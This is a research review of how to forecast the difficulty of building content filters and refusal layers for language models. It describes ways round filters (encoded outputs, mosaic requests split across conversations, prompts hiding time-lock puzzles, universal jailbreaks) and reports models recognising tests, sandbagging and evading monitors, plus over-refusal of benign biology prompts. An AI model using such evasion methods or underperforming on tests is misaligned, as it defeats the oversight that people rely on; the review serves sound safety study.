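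A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions on its own. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently. Adding a different kind of filter therefore seems to help more than adding a second of the same kind. Yang doesn't claim that the rules and judges fail independently, because the data could show only that there was no detectable link between their failures. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, which they weren't written to cover.

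New rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. Similarly, a developer could spend weeks improving a filter's test results without reducing the number of violations that reach users.

The results also depend on whether referrals to a human reviewer count as catches. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted and 9.8% if they didn't. A similar question arises when a content filter sends a request to a weaker model instead of blocking it.

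Yang's actions didn't come from anyone trying to get past the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed, by contrast, attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, using 100 harmful requests. The average correlation between two safeguards' failures was 0.585, excluding the one strong safeguard, a separate guard classifier. But the results of two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.620. The safeguards failed on the same requests mostly because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for how often the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards.

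The unprotected model's behaviour helped predict which requests would get past its safeguards, which seems to support the forecasting idea. But five of the safeguards barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 74% without any safeguards, so the protected and unprotected results were bound to be similar. The guard classifier cut the success rate to 3%. Its failures correlated only weakly with those of the other safeguards (0.01 to 0.11), though there were too few failures to show much of a pattern. It was also weaker against a different attack, which succeeded 19% of the time.

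When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all the safeguards together, more attacks succeeded than predicted from the separate results, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The false refusal rate was 83%, compared with a predicted 60%.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. This fits Yang's finding that different kinds of filter complement each other.

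None of these studies directly measures the correlation between failures of a model's own refusals and failures of an output filter. Sharma and colleagues come close with a sample of prompts from red-teamers. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the refusal-trained model, 2% with a prompt filter added, and 0.5% with an output filter added as well. The output filter therefore missed about a quarter of the harmful answers that got past the first two safeguards. Sharma and colleagues don't report what share it missed on its own, so it is unclear whether the failures were linked.

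### Filters on text from different models

A developer may also want to know whether a filter's error rates will be the same on a new model's text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on answers that ten chat models gave to attack prompts. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. Llama Guard 3 scored 91% on answers from Starling but 60% on answers from Llama 2. Eight of the nine guard models scored lowest on Llama 2's answers.

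Violation rates alone could explain some of this difference. Suppose a filter misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers. Its F1 score is 84% if half the answers are violations, but 59% if a tenth are. Llama 2's chat models refuse relatively often, so their answers may have contained fewer violations. Each score is also based on only 33 to 69 answers. The researchers suspect that guard models trained on answers from a single model transfer less well. That is plausible, but F1 scores can't establish that the miss rate changed.

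*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) has stronger evidence that the generating model matters. Eight models answered 6,795 harmful queries with retrieved documents attached. Guard models then judged each answer with and without the documents, and the study counted how often the verdict changed. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 changed their verdicts least often on answers from gemma-7b-it, while GPT-oss-20B changed its verdicts most often on those answers.

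This is a problem for any forecast that uses only the generating model. An unconstrained rate ranks the models in one order, but here the order depended on the guard, so no single ranking could have predicted the results for every guard. The experiment measured changes in verdicts, not miss rates, so the models' order by miss rate might still be more consistent across guards.

Probes depend more directly on the model because they read its activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one safety dataset and tested them on another. The score was the chance that a probe rates a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 50%. Standard probes averaged 78.3% across the two directions of transfer and 72.7% in the harder one. Changing the model as well as the dataset lowered the scores further.

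Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless compared filters that guarded two different Claude models. They argued that the choice of model made little difference because a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. That may be reasonable within one family of models, but the other results give some reason to measure a filter again when the model behind it changes.

### The missing direct test

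No published study appears to have tested whether a model's unconstrained rate predicts the error rates of an output filter, or the work needed to build one. The closest work, *CorrectGuard* (2026), describes models that estimate whether a filter's verdict on a particular text is right. On kinds of data the models hadn't seen, the best method was 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than always trusting the filter. But these models need a finished filter with known errors to learn from, so they can't help a developer decide which filter to build first.

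Sharma and colleagues published most of the necessary rates for one domain, that of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On their sample of red-team prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% of the time after refusal training. Refusal training therefore did little to suppress this content, while filters stopped nearly all of the remaining attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the red-teamers had written the prompts to get past filters and had often changed the meaning of the original questions. The 16% is therefore a poor measure of how readily the model would answer the questions themselves.

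Within that domain, red-teamers had to get ten questions answered. The hardest was answered in only 4 of the jailbreak reports, and the easiest in more than 30. The researchers' helpful-only models wrote reference answers to all ten. If they did so readily, the unconstrained rates could not have predicted which questions the safeguards would protect best.

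## Why some prohibited content is hard to recognise

Suppose a soft-drink company tells its chatbot never to name a particular rival brand. Without that rule, the model would name the brand in most conversations about cola. This unconstrained rate is high, but the filter is easy to build because it only has to search each answer for one name in a few spellings. A filter's difficulty depends on how clearly the rule separates prohibited text from permitted text, not on how often the model tends to write the prohibited text, so a filter can also be hard to build when the unconstrained rate is low.

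| | Clear boundary | Unclear boundary |
|---|---|---|
| High unconstrained rate | A rival's brand name | Personal medical advice, where the rule still allows general health information |
| Low unconstrained rate | A slur from a fixed list | Biology that could serve either vaccine research or a weapon |

These placements are plausible guesses, since nobody appears to have measured both properties on the same examples. Advice may belong in the top row, since *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models declined 47% of prompts about specialised advice, compared with about 95% of those about violent crimes. But these are constrained rates, and companies may simply permit more advice.

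A developer can at best use the unconstrained rate to work out which row a category belongs in. The column depends on the content and on the wording of the rule, so a developer can move a category to the other column by rewording the rule, without changing the model.

### When people disagree about the label

Developers train and test filters on examples that people or other models have labelled. If the labellers disagree, the filter has no fixed target.

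In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters for toxic comments, using a public dataset of 1.8 million comments, each rated by 4 to 10 people. The usual test treats the majority's answer as correct. Gordon and colleagues instead compared a classifier's output with each person's own opinion.

People also contradict themselves, so the researchers first had to separate slips from stable opinions. Some people had rated the same comment twice. If each rating departs from a person's usual answer with probability p, two ratings differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), which gives

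p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, 29.1% of repeated ratings differed, from which the method estimates that about 17.6% of ratings don't match the rater's stable opinion. For a comment that 60% of raters called toxic, it therefore discards about 18% of the ratings. It estimates that another 54% reflect a stable opinion that the comment is toxic, and 28% a stable opinion that it isn't.

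One classifier had a 97.3% chance of rating a random toxic comment above a random harmless one when toxicity was defined by the majority label, but only a 72.6% chance when it was defined by individual opinions. Improving the classifier would hardly have helped, because even one that always matched the majority label scored only 73.4% against individual opinions. Such a classifier would also have missed half of the cases in which a person found a comment toxic, because most other people found those comments acceptable.

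The problem was much smaller for tasks that left less room for opinion. Always giving the most popular answer matched 99.7% of individual opinions about which sense of a word a sentence used, and 91.1% about what a photo showed. The figure was 79.5% for rating adult content on web pages and 62.6% for judging whether news articles were credible.

A company can write its own definition and require labellers to follow it, so readers' opinions needn't limit its filter in the same way. Gordon and colleagues doubt that this helps much, citing a study in which giving people a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement. They expect much of the disagreement about social questions to be irreducible.

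Newer work suggests that a long enough definition can help. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco, which sells AI filters, wrote detailed rules for each category. The harassment rules are over 300 lines long and settle questions such as whether criticising a public figure's work counts. Three people and three language models applied the same rules to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 the three people or the three models did not all agree on when judging the user's intent.

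| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Nonviolent crime covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs, whereas one sentence can define hate speech fairly well. But the thirteenfold difference between these two categories in the human column probably exaggerates how much clearer the boundary of hate speech is. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so most of its conversations were presumably easy to recognise as not hate speech. Some people also labelled a crime as a related category, such as financial harm, when they should have judged each category separately.

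On real conversations from WildChat, pairs of models using a one-paragraph definition disagreed about 2 to 66 in every 1,000. With the long rules, disagreement between the strongest models fell below 3 in every 1,000. Part of the difficulty evidently came from the short definition, and the more complete rules removed it. The models may still share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

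Small filters may also struggle to apply long rules. With long rules, GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and cheap model, still disagreed about ten times as often as the larger models. But the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading model, did about as well as the larger models in most cases.

Disagreement is concentrated near the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a dataset built from prompts that a strong filter had misclassified. People agreed only moderately on these prompts, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with people's and reported a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts.

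Disagreement over labels limits how low a filter's measured error rate can go. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the examples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A filter that copied one of those models perfectly would appear wrong on 10% to 20% of examples if another model supplied the test labels. A target such as "misses under 1%" means little for a category with this much disagreement until someone decides what it prohibits.

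The unconstrained rate has the same problem, because a grader has to decide which answers are violations. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that agreement between pairs of automated safety judges was only 0.47 to 0.66 (kappa), and each judge was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than others. Overall trends were similar across judges, but a ranking of categories by unconstrained rate could still depend on the grader.

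Companies also draw the boundary between allowed and prohibited content in different places. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive queries to 15 models and counted refusals and evasive answers (*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*). DeepSeek's online service refused or evaded Chinese queries about religion almost 20 times as often as ChatGPT-4o-mini. One company's difficulty estimate for "religious content" may therefore be no use to another.

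### Permitted text that looks prohibited

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, permitted text can closely resemble prohibited text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A filter that reacts to the word "bomb" would block this question, but one that also uses the rest of the sentence could allow it.

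Biology is harder, because harmless and dangerous projects can use the same methods and vocabulary. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested this with 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Within each set, only the target protein changed. The benign prompt used an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt used a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use prompt used either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. All the prompts described legitimate research.

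Nineteen models answered each prompt five times in May 2026. The table gives the refusal rates for six of them.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |

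Weidener and colleagues treat a large difference as a sign of good calibration. That is debatable, since a company could reasonably want its model to help with the legitimate dual-use projects too. But the change from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 is hard to defend on this test, because refusals of benign prompts more than doubled while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100%.

Models also refused some benign prompts much more often than others. Averaged over four Claude models, the refusal rate was 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure, 33.9% for designing a molecule that binds to a protein and 83.6% for designing an enzyme. All of these prompts concerned harmless human proteins, so "biology" is too broad a category for a single difficulty estimate. Models tended to refuse more often when the researchers had ranked the task in advance as closer to a usable product.

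Of the Claude refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy as the reason. Weidener and colleagues think this pattern fits a filter with a few standard messages better than case-by-case judgement by the model. If so, the figures mostly describe the kind of filter that a developer would want to assess in advance for how hard it will be to make reliable.

A filter can have a low overall false alarm rate and still block most legitimate conversations in one field. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about a legitimate protein-design project, and the filter blocks 77% of these conversations. Most protein designers would find the product useless, but the errors would add less than 0.008 percentage points to the overall rate, which is small even compared with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's best filter refused.

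There is less evidence on how false alarms differ between broad kinds of harm. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, in twelve categories. The models over-refused most on child sexual exploitation and on suicide and self-harm. The GPT-5 family, for example, refused 7% of prompts in the child exploitation category but answered nearly all of those about privacy and intellectual property.

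That ranking may reflect how cautious companies are more than how similar the permitted and prohibited texts are. The same may be true of the refusal rates for benign protein prompts, which ranged from 0% to 91.5% depending on the model. None of these studies isolated the effect of the content, which would require adjusting the filters until they missed the same share of prohibited text in every category and then comparing their false alarms.

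### When the wording changes but the meaning doesn't

Text that a model has memorised from its training data shows how much the choice of rule matters. A developer may want to stop the model from reproducing such text for copyright or privacy reasons. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that prevents this perfectly if "reproducing" means copying word for word.

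The filter checks every token before the model writes it. If the token would complete a sequence of ten tokens that appears on a stored list, the filter sets its probability to zero and the model picks another. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that always recognises a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't stored. The Bloom filter took 1.6 gigabytes to store the sequences that occurred at least ten times in 800 gigabytes of training text. The miss rate for those sequences is zero, however probable the model rates them.

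The models produced close copies instead of exact ones. They swapped "and" for "&", changed the punctuation or spacing, or misspelled a word. Changing one token breaks a ten-token match, and the model can then return to the original text until the next match is nearly complete. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences that equals 1 for identical texts. With the filter on, the average similarity to the original stayed around 0.6 for models of every size they tested.

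The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant that could block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake, but when they gave the variables French names, it wrote the whole function with French names throughout.

A rule against close copies would cover these cases, but its boundary is much less clear. Ippolito and colleagues counted a passage as copied if its BLEU score was above 0.75, and in the worst case this doubled the number of memorised passages compared with exact matching. They warn that the threshold probably flags some text that people wouldn't call copied and misses some that they would. What counts as copying also differs between code and prose, and there is no clear line between memorising a passage and knowing a fact.

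Changing the rule from "no verbatim copies" to "no close copies" therefore moves memorised text from the clear column of the table to the unclear one. This makes the filter much harder to build, but the model is just as likely to recite as before, so a forecast based on its unconstrained rate of verbatim copying would not change.

Filters that classify meaning are also sensitive to wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that safety monitors flagged fewer harmful requests as the wording became less explicit, even when the monitors read the model's internal activations.

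### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

Some theoretical results suggest that no filter can fully solve the problem. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove one about text in code. It has three premises:

1. If a text is prohibited, so is any reversible encoding of it that the user can decode.
2. The model can apply any encoding the user describes.
3. The filter has only the output to go on, with no information about which encodings the user can reverse.

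For any permitted sentence, some encoding turns a prohibited text into that sentence. The user might know the encoding, so by the first premise the filter has to block the sentence. The same argument applies to every other sentence, so a consistent filter must block either everything or nothing.

Practical filters can avoid this problem in several ways. The user has to choose an encoding before seeing the answer, and most simple ciphers produce gibberish, which a filter can block if the developer accepts blocking some harmless encoded text too. Models also make mistakes when they encode long passages, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with a code interpreter could avoid them. A filter that reads the prompt together with the answer will also often have access to the encoding instructions.

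Glukhov and colleagues reply that instructions can take the form of a program, and that no general method can determine what every possible program will do. They acknowledge that this result, Rice's theorem, strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is hard on real computers too.

Their other argument concerns what they call mosaic prompts, in which a user requests the parts of a prohibited whole in separate conversations, without encoding anything. Ransomware, for instance, includes a function that encrypts files, which is also a normal part of backup software. A filter that judges each conversation separately will let the whole through, even if it never misjudges an answer, provided that every part is permitted and the user knows how to combine them.

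Each of those conditions can fail. Someone who already knows how to assemble the parts gets less help from the model, though the model might also supply the overall plan. A company can also look for patterns across one account's conversations, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing user monitoring and access controls from computer security. How much a mosaic prompt achieves depends on whether the parts have common innocent uses. This is a property of the content, so measuring a model's inclination to write complete ransomware doesn't reveal it.

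### Filters with less computing power than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on filters that check prompts. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, because otherwise the developer could use the filter's computing power to answer the user. The filter must also accept ordinary prompts, and there must be a great many of them. Finally, they assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed, large number of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

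A standard time-lock puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square r, take the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat this t times. Someone who knows the primes can reduce the huge exponent first and finish in far fewer steps.

An attacker uses the puzzle's answer as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like random bits, and the attacker uses those bits to make the random choices in generating an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle in t steps to find the key, and carries out the request. A filter that runs for fewer than t steps cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

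The theorem establishes only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues construct one that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and acts on what it finds. They acknowledge that this behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The proof does not show how often a filter would fail with a model that was not built to help attackers.

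The theorem also covers only filters that work from outside the model. A probe that reads the model's activations uses the model's own computation, so it needn't repeat the t steps. The proof doesn't establish whether a probe would detect the hidden request.

Ball and colleagues have a second theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it relies on an unusual definition of harm, in which an output is harmful if it conceals a puzzle whose solution is harmful, so the text can look identical to a safe answer. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Their result is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, than to readable weapon instructions.

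The constructions in these proofs work in much the same way whether the hidden text is an insult or a recipe for a poison, so the proofs don't help to rank categories or explain why one filter takes a week to build and another takes months.

### Measuring the boundary before release

A developer can measure annotator agreement before there is any filter, or even a finished model. Several people apply the draft rule to the same examples, and the developer calculates

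kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of examples. Suppose two people agree on 90% of examples. If each labels half of the examples as prohibited, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If each labels only 5% as prohibited, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero. To compare kappa across categories, the developer needs a similar share of prohibited and borderline examples in each category.

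The other useful measurement is the false alarm rate on near misses, which are permitted texts that closely resemble prohibited ones. Matched sets like those of Weidener and colleagues are a good template, because the two versions differ only in the detail that determines whether the text is prohibited. Before the real filter exists, a general-purpose model that reads the written policy can stand in for it. The developer would set the stand-in to miss the same share of prohibited text in each category, then count how many near misses it blocks. The result is a rough guide, since the final filter may have different weaknesses.

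If people disagree, the developer should probably rewrite the rule before collecting more training data, as Berlin and Swanda did. If people agree but the stand-in blocks many near misses, the rule is clear enough and the classifier needs better examples or more context. A category with high agreement and few false alarms should be easy to filter even if its unconstrained rate is close to 1. A developer could check this prediction, but nobody appears to have compared either measurement with the work a finished filter took.

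## When users adapt or the model changes

A developer can measure a model's rates correctly and still get a bad forecast. Users may search for the prompts that work, and the model may behave differently in a test than in real use. After the measurement, the developer or its customers may retrain the model, or the developer may rewrite the rule.

### Equal averages, different worst prompts

Two hypothetical models each have a violation rate of 0.1% on ordinary traffic. Model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rule on any prompt. Model B always breaks it on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Over a million answers to ordinary users, each model produces about 1,000 violations, and the two can't be distinguished by a test that takes one answer per prompt.

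An attacker who tries prompts at random needs about 1,000 attempts to get a first violation from either model. Against A, each further violation takes about 1,000 more, so 50 violations take about 50,000 attempts. Against B, the attacker reuses the prompt that worked and gets 50 violations in about 1,050 attempts.

The attacker can also publish the prompt. If 1% of B's traffic switches to it, B's violation rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, while A's stays at 0.1% whatever people type. Real attackers usually do better than random search because they can learn from partial answers which changes to the prompt are helping. Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect that a bad prompt exists for many models, but not to expect that anyone will find it.

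Average performance can also improve while worst-case performance hardly changes. In the experiments with toxic pretraining data, for instance, the benefit was much clearer on ordinary prompts than under attack.

### How long experts need

The time an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak is a rough measure of the worst case. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the times that Davies reported by release date and type of request, along with two other comparisons.

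| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Company (same type of request) | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (well-defended closed model) |

Each row compares only one or two models, so these times are examples rather than averages. The times also come from specialists, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

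Like Davies, the institute attributes the differences mostly to companies' effort. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so more capable models weren't reliably harder to get past. The institute also suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against in areas with few harmless applications. That fits the argument that difficulty depends on the boundary between permitted and prohibited text, but biology has many harmless applications and was still among the best-defended areas.

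FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) later measured the worst case by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The highest estimate was more than 100 times the lowest. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

A low constrained rate is a poor guide to what an attacker gets after succeeding. The institute found that the prohibited information its jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. If a model's unconstrained rate is 90% and its constrained rate is 0.01%, the 90% is probably the better guide to its answers after a universal jailbreak, though neither rate measures how long it takes to find one.

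If ordinary users have started asking for different things, the developer can correct the forecast by measuring the average again on recent traffic. The new average won't help against people who search for failures, so the developer also needs red-teamers to look for the worst prompt they can find within a stated amount of time or money. The red-teamers have to repeat the search after each fix, because fixing one failure reveals little about how long the next will take to find.

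### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real conversations in 746 transcripts. Depending on the model, a random test was rated more test-like than a random real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, each company's newest did best. The experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it.

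There is less evidence about how behaviour changes. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 35 open models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with different notes attached. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when a note said a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when a note said the situation was real.

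Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results overstate how safe a model will be in use. These averages only weakly support that conclusion, because the models were about as careful when told that the situation was real as when told about a grader. Perhaps both notes drew attention to the possible harm. Calling the situation hypothetical made some models less careful, and raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points.

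Experiments on models' internal activations also disagree about whether recognising a test makes a model more or less likely to help with misuse. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards its internal representation of real use, attacks succeeded less often, by 7.5 percentage points. Steering it towards its representation of a test raised the success rate by the same amount. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of those results, suppressing the model's representations of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse. Steering can change other behaviour too, so neither result cleanly isolates the effect of recognising a test.

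The effect may also be small for many models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that measured the compliance gap, which is the difference in how often a model complies depending on the context it infers. Only five of the 25 models had a gap above 1%. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated awareness of a test had limited effect on what they did.

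### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when a prompt tells them to, and *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of a test can also induce it. In programming tasks, however, models wrote correct code even after stating in their reasoning that they would underperform. If that holds more widely, measurements of working malware may be less affected by sandbagging than measurements of written advice.

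Researchers have found little sign of unprompted sandbagging. The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no cases of a model reasoning about deliberately underperforming. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1.

For the newest models, the absence of detected cases is weaker evidence that there are none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could underperform without being caught. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. These results show that Astra can hide underperformance, but not that it does so without being pushed.

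### Which way the bias goes

The two kinds of behaviour distort the measured rates differently. Suppose a model's true unconstrained rate for ransomware is 60% and its true constrained rate is 5%. The table gives invented results for four ways the model might behave in a test.

| Behaviour in the test | Unconstrained rate | Constrained rate | Suppression (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in real use | 60% | 5% | 55 |
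| More cautious | 60% | 1% | 59 |
| Less cautious, because nothing seems real | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| Deliberately underperforms | 30% | 2.5% | 27.5 |

The second and third rows assume that the developer measures the unconstrained rate on a helpful-only model with no caution left. If that model still refuses sometimes, extra caution also lowers the unconstrained rate, and the measured suppression could be too large or too small. If it is less cautious in tests, the measured unconstrained rate could be too high.

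In the last row, the model writes faulty code in half of the cases where it could have written working ransomware. The constrained and unconstrained rates both fall by half, so the measured suppression also falls by half, even though the safeguard works as well as before. The unconstrained rate has more room to fall, because a constrained rate near zero can hardly drop further.

These errors lead to different planning mistakes. Extra caution makes the refusal layer look stronger than it is, so the developer may build too weak a filter behind it. Underperformance can make the model look unable to produce the content, so the developer may build no filter.

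Running the same test again won't correct either error, because the model will probably behave the same way. The developer needs a test that is harder for the model to recognise. Replaying real conversations is the most promising option so far, since GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. But some clues remain. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the model that originally wrote a conversation still affected how test-like it seemed, even after another model had rewritten the conversation's last nine messages.

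Realistic prompts may not expose underperformance if a model hides an ability for some other reason. The AI Security Institute also tried classifiers that read a model's activations for signs of sandbagging. They worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

### When training changes the model

A rate also goes out of date when the developer trains a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The share of requests not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI attributes the change to new training techniques. A forecast for Astra based on Sol's rate would have been far too pessimistic.

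Customers can also change a model by finetuning it on their own data. Qi and colleagues found that harmful examples can remove refusals within a few training steps. But for most customers, the effect of harmless data matters more.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) cites several studies in which training on harmless data weakened safety. Li and colleagues (2025) found that training on examples of step-by-step reasoning can make the problem worse. In studies of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that training search agents to be more helpful could make them less safe, and Hahm and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for training meant to improve agents' abilities. All three studies measured safety by how models respond to harmful requests.

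A constrained rate measured before finetuning isn't enough to predict how quickly a model's safety will fade. Huang and colleagues found that the speed also depends on how varied the model's safety examples were.

### Safety training that mostly lasted

Plaut found that most of the effect of safety training survived in agents, despite expecting the same fragility. The experiments, first published in March 2026, used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without specifying the new dose. An unsafe agent guesses a dose and enters it in the patient's record, while a safe one asks the user what the dose should be. Another language model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

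The four models tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters and had already been through their developers' safety training. They still scored poorly on safety, mostly because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained them on safety first, using DPO, and then trained them on helpfulness. Other copies received only one of the two kinds of training. The measure of how much safety survived is

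persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

For example, suppose the average safety score is 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.0 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.26 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence is then (2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0), or 0.84. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 means that it erased the effect of the safety training.

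The table gives the results for two settings of β, which again controls how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model.

| Model | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the averages run from 0.79 to 0.90 and from 0.76 to 0.94. Plaut scored the models on tasks they hadn't trained on, using a different evaluator from the one that scored their training data, so the models hadn't just learned one evaluator's quirks.

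When Plaut reversed the order, safety training erased nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness. The average persistence of that gain was 0.11 and 0.04.

Weak helpfulness training could explain both results. If the training had changed nothing, safety persistence would be 1 and helpfulness persistence would be 0, which is close to what Plaut found. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. The models scored fairly well on helpfulness at the start, so they may have had little left to learn.

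### Why the results might differ

If the persistence is real, the most likely reason for the difference is what counts as safe. On ToolEmu, a complete refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while pointing out what is missing and offering the user clear options typically scores 3 and 2. Training for helpfulness therefore strongly discourages refusals but only slightly discourages careful questions. Plaut similarly suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap in agent tasks.

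On this view, both sets of results could be right, because finetuning would tend to erode refusals of harmful requests while leaving an agent's habit of checking before it acts mostly intact. The content filters and refusal layers discussed here are closer to the first case, so Plaut's result is limited evidence that they would remain reliable after finetuning.

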